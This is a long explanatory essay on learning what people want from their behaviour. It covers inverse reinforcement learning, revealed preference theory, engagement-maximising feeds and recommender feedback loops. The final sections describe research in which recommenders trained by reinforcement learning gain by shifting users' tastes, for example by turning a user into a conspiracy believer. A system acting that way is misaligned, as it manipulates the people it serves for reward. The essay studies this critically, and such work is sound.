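Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Watching the driver in other cities wouldn't help, because someone who wants to be late and always picks the worst route for that goal would take the fastest road there too. All four pairs predict the same trips, but they imply very different advice. An app that modelled the driver as wanting to be late would send her the longest way round.

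Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data can't single out the driver's reward. Here each theory is a pair, a planner and a reward, and they measure its simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra lines of code can run its planner on its reward, which gives the driver's policy. A few more can turn this policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and pair it with a reward of zero. This new pair is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one, so it is also among the simplest explanations.

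Simplicity can't distinguish what people want from its exact opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of the true reward and make the true planner reverse the sign before using it, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is probably more complicated than the empty ones in the table. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs they do give assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has a very short name.

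#### What would rule out the wrong pairs?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add *normative assumptions* about which preferences are likely or which ways of choosing are reasonable. People must share assumptions of this kind, because they constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. IRL already includes one such assumption, since the logit makes better routes more likely than worse ones. This rules out the driver who wants to be late.

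This makes the result less alarming for a navigation company, since nobody seriously believes that most drivers want to be late. It is a bigger problem where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may value them more than sleep, or she may have meant to stop at midnight. The standard choice model treats the late night as evidence that she prefers the videos, and more nights of the same data would make that estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right.

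Another approach is to infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that does this. It can work because the researchers consider a limited set of planners. If that set also included a planner that always chooses the opposite of what the person wants, the ambiguity would return.

A less restrictive version starts with a near-rational planner and adjusts it to fit behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such method as a promising first attempt. The starting point acts as the normative assumption, because the method will tend to reach a sensible planner nearby before a perverse one far away.

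These replies make inference possible, but their assumptions can't be tested with the same log. A company that says it has used a model to learn what users want should therefore be able to say which planners it ruled out and why.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Most analysts would accept that people are roughly rational and hope that the logit model is close enough. A mismatch between the assumed choice model and how people actually choose is called *misspecification*. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate derive how far behaviour can depart from each standard choice model before the inferred reward goes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

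Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They agree that someone could design small biases that make the error in the reward arbitrarily large. But they find that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the choice model, so improving the choice model would reliably improve the reward. They checked their theory on control tasks with both simulated and human data.

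The two conclusions are compatible, because the error in the estimated reward depends on where the choice model is wrong. Estimates for rarely chosen options are especially sensitive. Imagine a side road so slow that only 1 driver in 100,000 would choose it, but another 1 in 1,000 take it by accident. An analyst who assumes that every turn is a choice would count about 101 drivers in 100,000 as choosing the road. Under the logit, this raises the road's estimated reward by 4.6 points, which is equivalent to 18 minutes of driving at the toll example's 0.256 points a minute. If 10% of drivers chose the road, the same number of wrong turns would change the estimate by the equivalent of less than 3 seconds.

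Wrong assumptions about how far people look ahead can also cause serious errors in the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who can see only a few steps ahead on a grid, so she heads for a small reward nearby instead of a much larger one further away. A logit model that assumes she can see both rewards infers that the nearby one is almost as large as the distant one.

The same study simulated several kinds of irrational behaviour and tried to infer the reward in random decision problems and a driving task. When the analyst knew the kind of irrationality, the irrationality sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier. It did far less harm than wrongly assuming the logit. MTRec's treatment of misleading headlines has the same weakness, since it assumes readers foresee how a click will affect the rest of their session.

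A good fit doesn't rule out such errors. RHIP and MaxEnt are based on different assumptions about how drivers plan but match almost the same share of trips, so the analyst can't be sure that the interpretation of the rewards under either model is correct.

### What a learned reward is still good for

The safest use of a learned reward is to predict what people will do in familiar conditions. This requires accurate choice probabilities but not the right reward, and analysts can test those probabilities directly on new data from the same conditions. Shaping, rescaling or even reversing the reward doesn't change the predictions, provided that the analyst keeps the reward together with the planner that fits it.

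Finding routes to new destinations is almost as safe. Shaping cancels out when comparing routes between the same two points, and rescaling the reward doesn't change the best route. The main risk is that a road doesn't have one fixed reward. Some drivers use small streets near the end of a trip but avoid them in the middle, so a reward learned from people who live on those streets could send other drivers down them mid-trip.

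Closing a road is a harder test. If the logit is right, data from before the closure determine the prediction. But suppose that a third of drivers use the tunnel, and the rest divide equally between two bridge routes that differ only by one side street. If that side street closes, the logit predicts that the tunnel's share will rise from a third to a half, although most of the affected drivers would probably switch to the other bridge route. The logit could fit unlimited data from before the closure perfectly and still make this mistake.

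Other changes to the network need more information. A new road has no trips, so its score has to come from features such as length and speed limit. If many drivers move to it, travel times will also change. A reward learned from individual trips can't supply a model of how travellers slow each other down, and Tran and colleagues point out that the analyst also needs one in this case.

Claims about welfare depend most on assumptions from outside the log. A navigation company can reasonably estimate how many minutes drivers would accept to avoid a toll, if its choice model is roughly right and drivers knew their options. But it can't use the same trips to compare how well off different people are. A company that runs a feed can claim that viewers are better off only if it assumes they tend to choose what is good for them, because its log would look the same if they didn't.

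## Does choosing something mean preferring it?

A commuter takes a 25-minute road to work every morning, although a toll road would be faster. Tran and colleagues give six explanations for such a detour, and the explanations differ in what would get her to take the toll road.

| Why she seems to avoid the toll road | What would change her route |
|---|---|
| The toll costs too much | A lower toll |
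| She has to drop a child at school by a fixed time | A school bus |
| She has no suitable vehicle for it | Access to one |
| She doesn't know how much time it saves | Better information |
| Other drivers have jammed it | Less traffic |
| The GPS record has a gap | Nothing, since she may already use it |

Only the first cause is mainly about how much she minds paying. But if she takes the detour on 19 mornings out of 20, a logit model that can give each road any score will put the toll road ln 19, or about 2.9 points, below the detour, whatever the cause.

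The reason drivers take a road matters once conditions change. In the toll example, suppose that 20 of the 100 drivers on each trip have to stop at a school on the free road. The arithmetic is the same as when the app showed 20 drivers only that road. The toll is worth 4.0 minutes to the drivers who have a choice, but an analyst who doesn't know about the school estimates 5.6. If the operator abolishes the toll, this analyst predicts that 74 drivers will use the toll road on trip A. The true number would be 65, because 20 drivers would still have to stop at the school.

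### Limits and dislikes

Tran and colleagues deal with this by modelling four things separately: what is possible, what the traveller wants, how she turns those wants into choices, and how a device records the trip. The school deadline then limits what is possible and the GPS gap is a recording fault, so neither belongs in the reward.

A legal ban also limits what is possible, so it differs from even a very strong dislike. A driver who hates a narrow lane will still use it if it saves enough time, and the analyst can estimate how much time is enough from the trips on which she used it. If nobody in the log uses a closed road, no finite penalty fits best, because a larger one always makes the log slightly more probable. The penalty grows until some training setting stops it, so its final size depends on that setting and not on how much drivers dislike the road.

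Some limits apply to a whole day's travel. An electric car with 30 km of charge left can make one 20 km detour but not two, and a driver may have a fixed amount to spend on tolls. Tran and colleagues suggest tracking such budgets as part of the traveller's state, since a single number per road can't represent them.

Inferring limits and rewards together from the same trips works poorly, because either can explain why someone avoids a road. Tran and colleagues recommend using other evidence as well, such as traffic regulations, people's own statements about which options they had, or behaviour in several situations. If the commuter switches to the toll road in the school holidays, the deadline becomes a more likely explanation for avoiding it before, though lighter holiday traffic could also explain the switch.

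In all six explanations, the commuter's circumstances could account for what she did. A harder case is a viewer who means to watch videos for 40 minutes, watches for two hours and regrets it. She could have closed the app at any time, and she knew what the app was like.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a viewer to a party guest who has nearly finished a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would be fine if it held salad.

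Kleinberg and colleagues model the viewer as two selves. After each video, the reflective self wants another with probability q. It gets an average value of v from each video it wants, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. Once it has had enough, it would like to leave. But the impulsive self reacts faster, and each video has a probability p of making it continue, in which case the next video starts before the reflective self can decide. They call p the *moreishness* of the content.

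The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and the impulsive self adds another p/(1 − p), which bring no value and still use up time. The averages for a session are therefore

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

reflective value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if it expects a positive value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video lasts 4 minutes, W is 1 point, v is 3 and q is 0.9. The viewer then wants 10 videos, or 40 minutes. Now the company makes its feed more moreish and changes nothing else.

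| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Minutes | Reflective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 44 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 76 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 116 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.95, she watches for almost two hours and is barely better off than if she had never opened the app. At 0.96, a session would leave her 4 points worse off, so she quits. A company that measured only minutes watched would see steady improvement until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises viewing always gives the reflective self exactly zero value.

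Viewing can also rise for a good reason. Suppose the company starts again from p = 0.5 and finds videos that interest the reflective self for longer, so that she wants 18 instead of 10. She then watches 19, the same number as at p = 0.9, but the reflective value is 35 instead of 11.

More detailed data on session length wouldn't necessarily help, because swapping p and q in this model leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. For example, people who want 12 videos and drift through 7 more would produce the same distribution as people who want 8 and drift through 11, although the reflective value is 17 for the first group and 5 for the second.

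The model also lets us compare design changes. A reminder to take a break is like a video with no value that neither hooks nor satisfies the viewer. When p = 0.95, replacing 1 video in 20 with a reminder shortens the session from 29 items to about 20 and raises its reflective value from 1 to 10. When p = 0.5, the reminders have almost no effect beyond wasting a little of her time. If the company judged the reminders by viewing in an A/B test, it would reject them in both cases.

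### When engagement is still a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed that maximises engagement isn't the one that serves users best, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer with less valuable videos. The second can happen even if users have no impulsive self, for example when a feed shows them a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

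So engagement is a good guide when no video is very moreish and all of them are about equally valuable. The paper gives a limit on how much the viewer can lose. Suppose p is never above 0.1, v is always within 0.05 of 3, and the best feed has sessions of about 10 videos. Choosing the feed with the most viewing then leaves her at most 1.3 points worse off, out of about 20. If p can be as high as 0.9, the limit is more than 27 points, which is too high to guarantee anything.

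Moreishness isn't always bad, since a gripping video may also be a better one. If v rises with moreishness, say v = 3 + p, the reflective value increases from 20 at p = 0 to about 25 at p = 0.68. As p rises further, viewing keeps increasing but the reflective value falls, reaching zero when the viewer watches about 40 videos. A company could therefore be right to follow engagement at first but wrong to continue once p passes 0.68.

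The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that every video comes from the same distribution and that the reflective self correctly predicts how badly the impulsive self will behave. Its most important assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues state, is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. People who set time limits on their own phones seem to agree, at least about some of their use. But the assumption can't be proved within the model, and economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether there are "actual" preferences behind a person's choices.

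### Is a preference more than a pattern of choices?

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to remove utility from the theory of consumer demand. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces what followed. The reasoning behind the programme runs roughly like this:

1. Economists can observe what people choose but can't measure utility.
2. Economic theory should rest on what economists can observe.
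3. If someone's choices are consistent enough, some utility function will reproduce all of them.
4. Economists can therefore use preferences and utility as a summary of choices, without claiming anything about the mind.

Hendrik Houthakker proved the third step for consumer demand in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct the utility function from a finite set of choices. Economists use such functions to predict choices they haven't observed, and companies use learned rewards in the same way.

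Beck separates this research programme from the stronger claims that choices are the only evidence economists should use and that a preference is just a pattern of choices. A navigation company can use the programme to predict routes without accepting either claim. The company needs something like the second claim to say that the routes themselves show what drivers prefer.

The usual objection to that claim is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes eating wasabi this way would predict his later choices badly. A driver who takes a familiar 25-minute road when an unfamiliar one takes 18 may also be acting on a false belief. If she thinks the unfamiliar road takes half an hour, her choice is evidence that she prefers to arrive sooner.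 A model that assumes she knows the true times would infer that she is willing to drive 7 minutes longer to take the familiar road.

Drivers can have good reasons for such beliefs. Some participants in Samson and Sumi's study left recommended routes because the app's guidance hadn't matched what they had experienced on the road.

Amartya Sen added a different objection in 1973, using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they follow a rule against betraying a partner. Both benefit, but an observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that each preferred to stay silent, even though each would have served less time by confessing. Sen later called this kind of motive *commitment*. A driver acts on commitment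 if she avoids a fast street because she thinks people shouldn't drive past a playground, even though her trip takes longer.

Sen's objection is less useful for explaining the viewer's behaviour. She wasn't keeping a promise when she watched for two hours, and she had no false belief about what the next video would be like. Her case suggests that people can choose something they don't prefer even without commitment or error.

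On Daniel Hausman's view, as Thoma (2021) summarises it in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, someone prefers one option to another if she judges it better after taking every relevant consideration into account. Duty is one of those considerations, so the driver who avoids the playground does prefer the slower street. Beliefs are separate from this evaluation. Someone's choice follows from her evaluation, what she believes and what she is able to do, so an analyst needs to know two of these to infer the third.

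On Hausman's account, the driver on the familiar road may well prefer the fast road and be wrong about which one it is. The account is harder to apply to the viewer because, as Beck points out, it leaves almost no room for choosing against one's preference. Either she judged at eleven o'clock that another video was better than going to bed and changed her mind in the morning, or she never compared the two. If she changed her mind, she made two sincere evaluations, and Hausman's definition doesn't determine which is the better guide to her welfare. If she never compared them, her viewing shows no preference.

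### Thoma's defence

Thoma thinks the economists were closer to the truth. Suppose someone drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To treat her choices as consistent, a model has to give her a detailed preference for coffee on days without a meeting and tea on days with one. But on Monday she wanted coffee and didn't think about meetings at all. People have general desires, such as a liking for coffee, and seldom form the detailed rankings that decision theory needs. Thoma concludes that those rankings describe patterns of choice rather than mental states.

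A theory of choice patterns has the practical advantage that it can cover choices made from habit, impulse or long thought. Researchers have even applied it to rats and pigeons. Thoma doesn't deny that people have desires, and she thinks a well-described pattern of choices can help us work out what they are.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, also replies to the wasabi problem. She accepts that economists have to take account of beliefs when they describe a person's options. The description has to match what the person believes and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change their choice. Sam chose "what he takes to be avocado", so his choice reveals nothing about wasabi. The driver chose "a 25-minute road she knows" over "a road she expects to take half an hour". That preference is consistent with choosing the fast road once she knows its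 true travel time.

Beck replies that Thoma has brought motives back into this description without calling them motives. The driver believes countless things about the two roads, including the colour of the crash barriers, but the analyst keeps only the beliefs that would change the driver's choice. The obvious reason they would change it is that she cares about the features they describe.

He also argues that treating preferences as real causes is useful because it makes a model easier to prove wrong. Suppose researchers observe the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. The rule that she always prefers coffee summarises her observed choices perfectly, but it is false as a claim about what produces them, and her choice on the first day with an important meeting will show this. Thoma can reply that the coffee drinker's preferences cover hypothetical choices too. But a log holds only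 actual choices, so a company that wants to know what she would choose on a meeting day needs some theory of why she chooses as she does.

Thoma's account gives an accurate but limited description of the viewer. Asked at eight o'clock, she chooses to watch for 40 minutes, but at nine, when a video has just finished, she chooses to watch another. An analyst can record both patterns and use them to make predictions. The patterns don't show which one a company should try to satisfy, and Thoma's defence doesn't require them to.

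### Which choice should count?

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to build a measure of welfare on choices alone, even when the choices conflict. They think choices should guide policy "because they are choices", whether or not they reflect a true preference. Bernheim argues elsewhere that the alternatives, inferring well-being from behaviour or measuring it directly, both have serious conceptual difficulties.

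Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision by the available options and the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of the outcome. Examples are the time of the decision, the default option and how a screen presents the alternatives. Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

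This rule can never produce a circular ranking. Suppose someone unambiguously chose a lecture over a comedy, the comedy over football, and football over the lecture. Offered all three, she couldn't choose any of them, because a better option would always be available. People do choose something, so such a circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

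This approach leaves many options unranked. The viewer chooses 40 minutes of videos at eight o'clock and two hours at nine, so neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other. Bernheim and Rangel refuse to remove the conflict by treating "two hours chosen at eight" and "two hours chosen at nine" as different options, because that would make her choices useless to anyone deciding on her behalf. A planner can give her two hours of videos but can't give her "two hours chosen by her at nine". An app that plays the next video automatically is in the planner's position, with two conflicting choices to guide it.

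The framework does let an analyst exclude some choices. Some people would exclude the choice at nine because temptation distorts it, while others would exclude the choice at eight because people underestimate in advance how much fun the videos will be. Bernheim and Rangel write that choice patterns alone cannot settle which choice to exclude. Kleinberg and colleagues' model in effect excludes the choice at nine.

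The driver's case is easier. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a person's options depend partly on what information she has. Picking the familiar road before she sees the travel times therefore doesn't conflict with picking the fast road afterwards. If she always takes the familiar road after seeing the times, the rule accepts that choice. It is less clear how to treat her choice if the app showed her the right time and she didn't believe it.

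### Is there a rational person underneath?

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology is used to explain only the errors, and nobody explains how the inner agent gets its preferences.

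One experiment shows why removing errors from people's choices may not reveal an underlying preference. Students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational because everyone could leave with the same things, but this doesn't show that either figure is mistaken, and there may be no third figure that a rational student would have given.

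In another experiment, office workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour. It would be odd to base next week's snack on today's hunger, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack is the rational choice.

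Route choice can depend on the question in a similar way. In a web survey that Samson and Sumi cite, drivers most often considered whether a route was the fastest. When the same survey asked them to choose a route home on a mock navigation screen, 49.1% picked the fuel-efficient one and 18.4% the fastest.

A feed also resembles the cafeteria that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use to defend *nudges*, which steer people without removing options. Customers tend to take the food at the front of the counter, so the director can't avoid influencing them and might as well put the healthy food there. Sunstein and Thaler say the aim is to make people better off by their own judgement. But they also argue that customers whose choices depend on the display have no well-formed preferences. Infante and colleagues ask how the director can then find out what the customers' own judgement is.

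They accept that some mistakes are clear. Household energy suppliers may sell an identical product at different prices, and a customer who pays more because the tariffs confused her has made an error. The driver's case is similar if all she wants is to arrive early, because a clock can show that she picked the wrong road. The viewer's case is closer to the chocolate bar. With perfect self-control she would stick to her plan, but that only helps if the plan was right, and she may have made it out of guilt about enjoying herself.

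Hausman endorses purification as a way to measure welfare but has doubts about nudging people towards the result. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to his comments, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be a coherent version of what someone already wants, with no inner agent doing the reasoning. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it is less convincing as a method for choosing between the two mug prices, since a student could become coherent by raising the lower one or lowering the higher one. Similarly, the viewer could either stop earlier or stop feeling bad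 about watching for so long.

### Reasons behind the choices

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to treating preferences as basic. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. A reward function records that someone ranked one option above another, but not why. Without the reasons, the paper argues, a model is unlikely to predict what the person would endorse in a new situation.

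One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. A person first *evaluates* each option by several standards, such as whether a film is funny or well made. She then *commensurates* the standards, which means weighing them against each other for the situation she is in, and finally *decides*. The second stage can fail. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may find neither better, but may not find them equally good. A single number per option can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

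On this account, the viewer may sincerely have judged both that the videos were funny and that the evening was wasted. The log records only how she weighed those judgements at nine o'clock. The driver may care about both arriving early and not getting lost with a child in the car, and may weigh these differently on the way to an airport.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want a better theory of mistakes than the random noise in the logit. They favour *resource rationality*, which explains many errors as a sensible use of limited time and attention. The driver's habit of taking a known road may be reasonable because it saves her the effort of planning, even if it makes her trip 7 minutes longer. They think this assumption could help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating wants from biases, because it limits which ways of choosing are plausible. The assumption also gives more weight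 to choices that people make after longer thought.

But they then connect preferences with how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". This is very close to purification, and Infante and colleagues' objection applies here too. A more thoughtful version of the viewer might go to bed or decide that her evening was fine, and the theory needs a further reason for favouring one over the other.

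A defender of learned rewards can also reply that a richer model is harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may reveal too little about the standards people use, and that rewards are useful partly because they are compact. They suggest that language models could supply some of the missing information, because they have learned from text how people use words such as "helpful". A company would then depend on both its log and what the language model has learned about those words.

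*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the argument about constructed preferences by pointing out that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences could do well by changing what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider learned rewards suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. Choosing a route usually qualifies, since most drivers can say roughly how many minutes a toll road must save them to be worth the toll. For other tasks, they propose that a system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would have to agree on.

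By such a standard, a good navigation service might show the driver how long the unfamiliar road takes and how difficult its junctions are, then let her choose. A good feed might ask the viewer at the start how long she wants to stay, then turn off autoplay when the time is up. Neither rule requires knowing what the user truly prefers. Agreeing on the rule for the feed would be harder, because it would interrupt viewers who enjoy their long evenings in order to help those who regret theirs.

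## What happens when the system shapes the behaviour it learns from?

When a viewer watches for two hours, the company logs what she watched and uses it to train the feed she sees next. That feed limits what she can watch, and her new choices become training data in turn. Navigation apps work the same way. The app suggests routes, many drivers follow them, and the company uses the recorded trips to train the next suggestions. Over several rounds, users can appear to prefer something because the system happened to show it to them.

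Suppose a feed shows each of 1,000 people one of two videos that they like equally. It happens to show A to 600 people and B to 400, and 20% of each group click, so the log has 120 clicks on A and 80 on B. An analyst who treats these clicks as choices between the two videos would use the logit to infer that A's reward is higher by ln(120/80), or about 0.41.

If the next policy shows each video in proportion to e^reward, the split stays at 600 to 400, and every new log seems to confirm the reward gap. If the policy reacts more strongly and uses e^(2 × reward), A gets 692 showings and B gets 308, which doubles the gap to 0.81. In the next round, A gets 835 showings and the gap doubles again to 1.62, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

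Dividing clicks by showings removes this error, since both videos have a click rate of 20%. But a system can still stop showing a good video too early. If B appears only 10 times, there is an 11% chance that nobody clicks on it. A policy that always shows the video with the higher click rate would then never show B again, and the company could not discover the mistake from the log unless it showed some videos at random.

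### Narrower data

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated many rounds of this loop with 100 users whose tastes were fixed. Each user chose one item per step, and ten new items became available at each step. They tested four common kinds of recommender, based on popularity, item attributes, social connections and patterns in past choices, and compared them with a random recommender and an ideal one based on users' actual tastes.

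The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and compared their choices. Similar people should choose some of the same things, so the researchers measured the overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced. When they trained the recommenders only once, this excess was small and soon faded. When they retrained them at every step, it kept growing for all four, with no matching gain in how much users liked their choices. Users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap.

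The loop also distorts tests on old data, because a log collected under one recommender favours new recommenders that resemble that recommender. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, the film-rating data that researchers also used to test GraphRAG-IRL. The MovieLens site recommends films based on patterns in users' ratings, so methods that do the same will probably score better on its data than they should.

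In the simulation, retraining can narrow behaviour even if tastes stay fixed, but the simulation can't measure how much this happens on a real service, where people can search, follow a friend's link or leave. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, includes a new implementation of the model, so other researchers can more easily vary such assumptions. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data, the idea behind YouTube's off-policy correction, could reduce the excess overlap and give users more value.

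### Users who steer the feed

Users may press "like" to influence the algorithm as well as to react to a song. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a music player they built. The player chose songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so the groups differed only in what the researchers told them. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. After a warm-up, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no information.

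Participants in the likes group rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than people who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to train the algorithm.

The group given instructions about listening time rated about three fewer songs than the group given no information, even though those instructions never mentioned likes. This suggests that participants already assumed likes mattered and used them less when they heard otherwise, rather than simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

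In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real services. This figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others ignored songs they liked because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. A model that takes these responses at face value would be wrong about which songs these listeners like.

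Some users also try to change what other people see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 of 100 survey respondents said they had interacted with or avoided content for this reason. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. The driver in Samson and Sumi's study was also trying to influence the system when he kept Waze running on his usual route, hoping the app would learn it.

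In principle, IRL can handle such behaviour. MTRec's model of the user accounts for the value of what happens after a click, which could include better recommendations later. But people act on what they believe about the algorithm, and the log doesn't record their beliefs. If a company announces that it will count likes differently, people may start clicking differently even though their tastes haven't changed, and a reward learned from the old clicks will predict the new ones badly. X's public weights create this risk, since users can read them and adjust what they click on.

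### Preferences that change

A feed may also change what people want. Someone might discover jazz through it, or lose interest in everything except celebrity feuds. Reinforcement learning trains the system to increase engagement over time, so if people with one taste are easier to keep engaged than people with another, training can produce a policy that moves users towards that taste, even if nobody at the company intends it.

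In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose behaviour a recommender could shape while learning from it. The users chose items according to a logit choice model, and their tastes drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

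They compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. They also trained a version of the long-term recommender with a penalty for shifting users' tastes. They then valued the items each user chose according to three sets of tastes:

| Tastes used to value the items | Immediate | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
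| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes the user would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose had almost no value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. That improvement was expected, because training now rewarded those scores directly.

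A company doesn't know its users' true tastes, so the researchers also trained the penalised recommender on a model of users learned only from displayed items and choices. It scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43, close to the scores of the version trained on the true simulated users. This suggests a company could look for harmful shifts before it launches a new feed. But the researchers gave their model the correct rule for how tastes lead to choices, which a company would have to guess.

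They also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting users' tastes, and noted that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The field experiment on X described earlier shows that a real feed can move people's political views, but not that it did so because the new views were easier to serve.

### Which preferences should count?

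The long-term recommender is the best of the three in the table when judged by users' current tastes, but the worst when judged by their initial tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use an extended Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change over time and the system's actions can influence it.

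In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first showing scores −100 because he hates it, but it turns him into a believer, and each later showing scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions at the time of each showing, three showings total +100, so converting him is the best policy over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this rule, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

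Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him only if he wasn't already a believer. If he was, it would keep him one and draw him back whenever he began to doubt. Following initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

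The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so almost any influence can pay |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old views or make the later person miserable |
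| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and may still influence them |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on altering how their preferences develop | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designers consider right | Requires a moral judgement by the designers, and may still push people away from that version |
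| Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. A short horizon rules out slow forms of influence, but it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives the system time to change people and benefit from the change. For a simple class of cases, there is a proof that changing a person is always the best policy once the horizon is long enough, provided the changed person would yield a higher average reward in the long run.

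Comparing people with what they would have become without the system requires knowing what that would have been. The 2022 simulation used a random feed as a substitute. A random feed has no aim, but it still influences people, and few would choose one.

The mathematics doesn't give us a way to tell manipulation from education either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example could describe influence that seems good. A student who hates her first weeks of piano practice and later loves playing would leave a log like Bob's.

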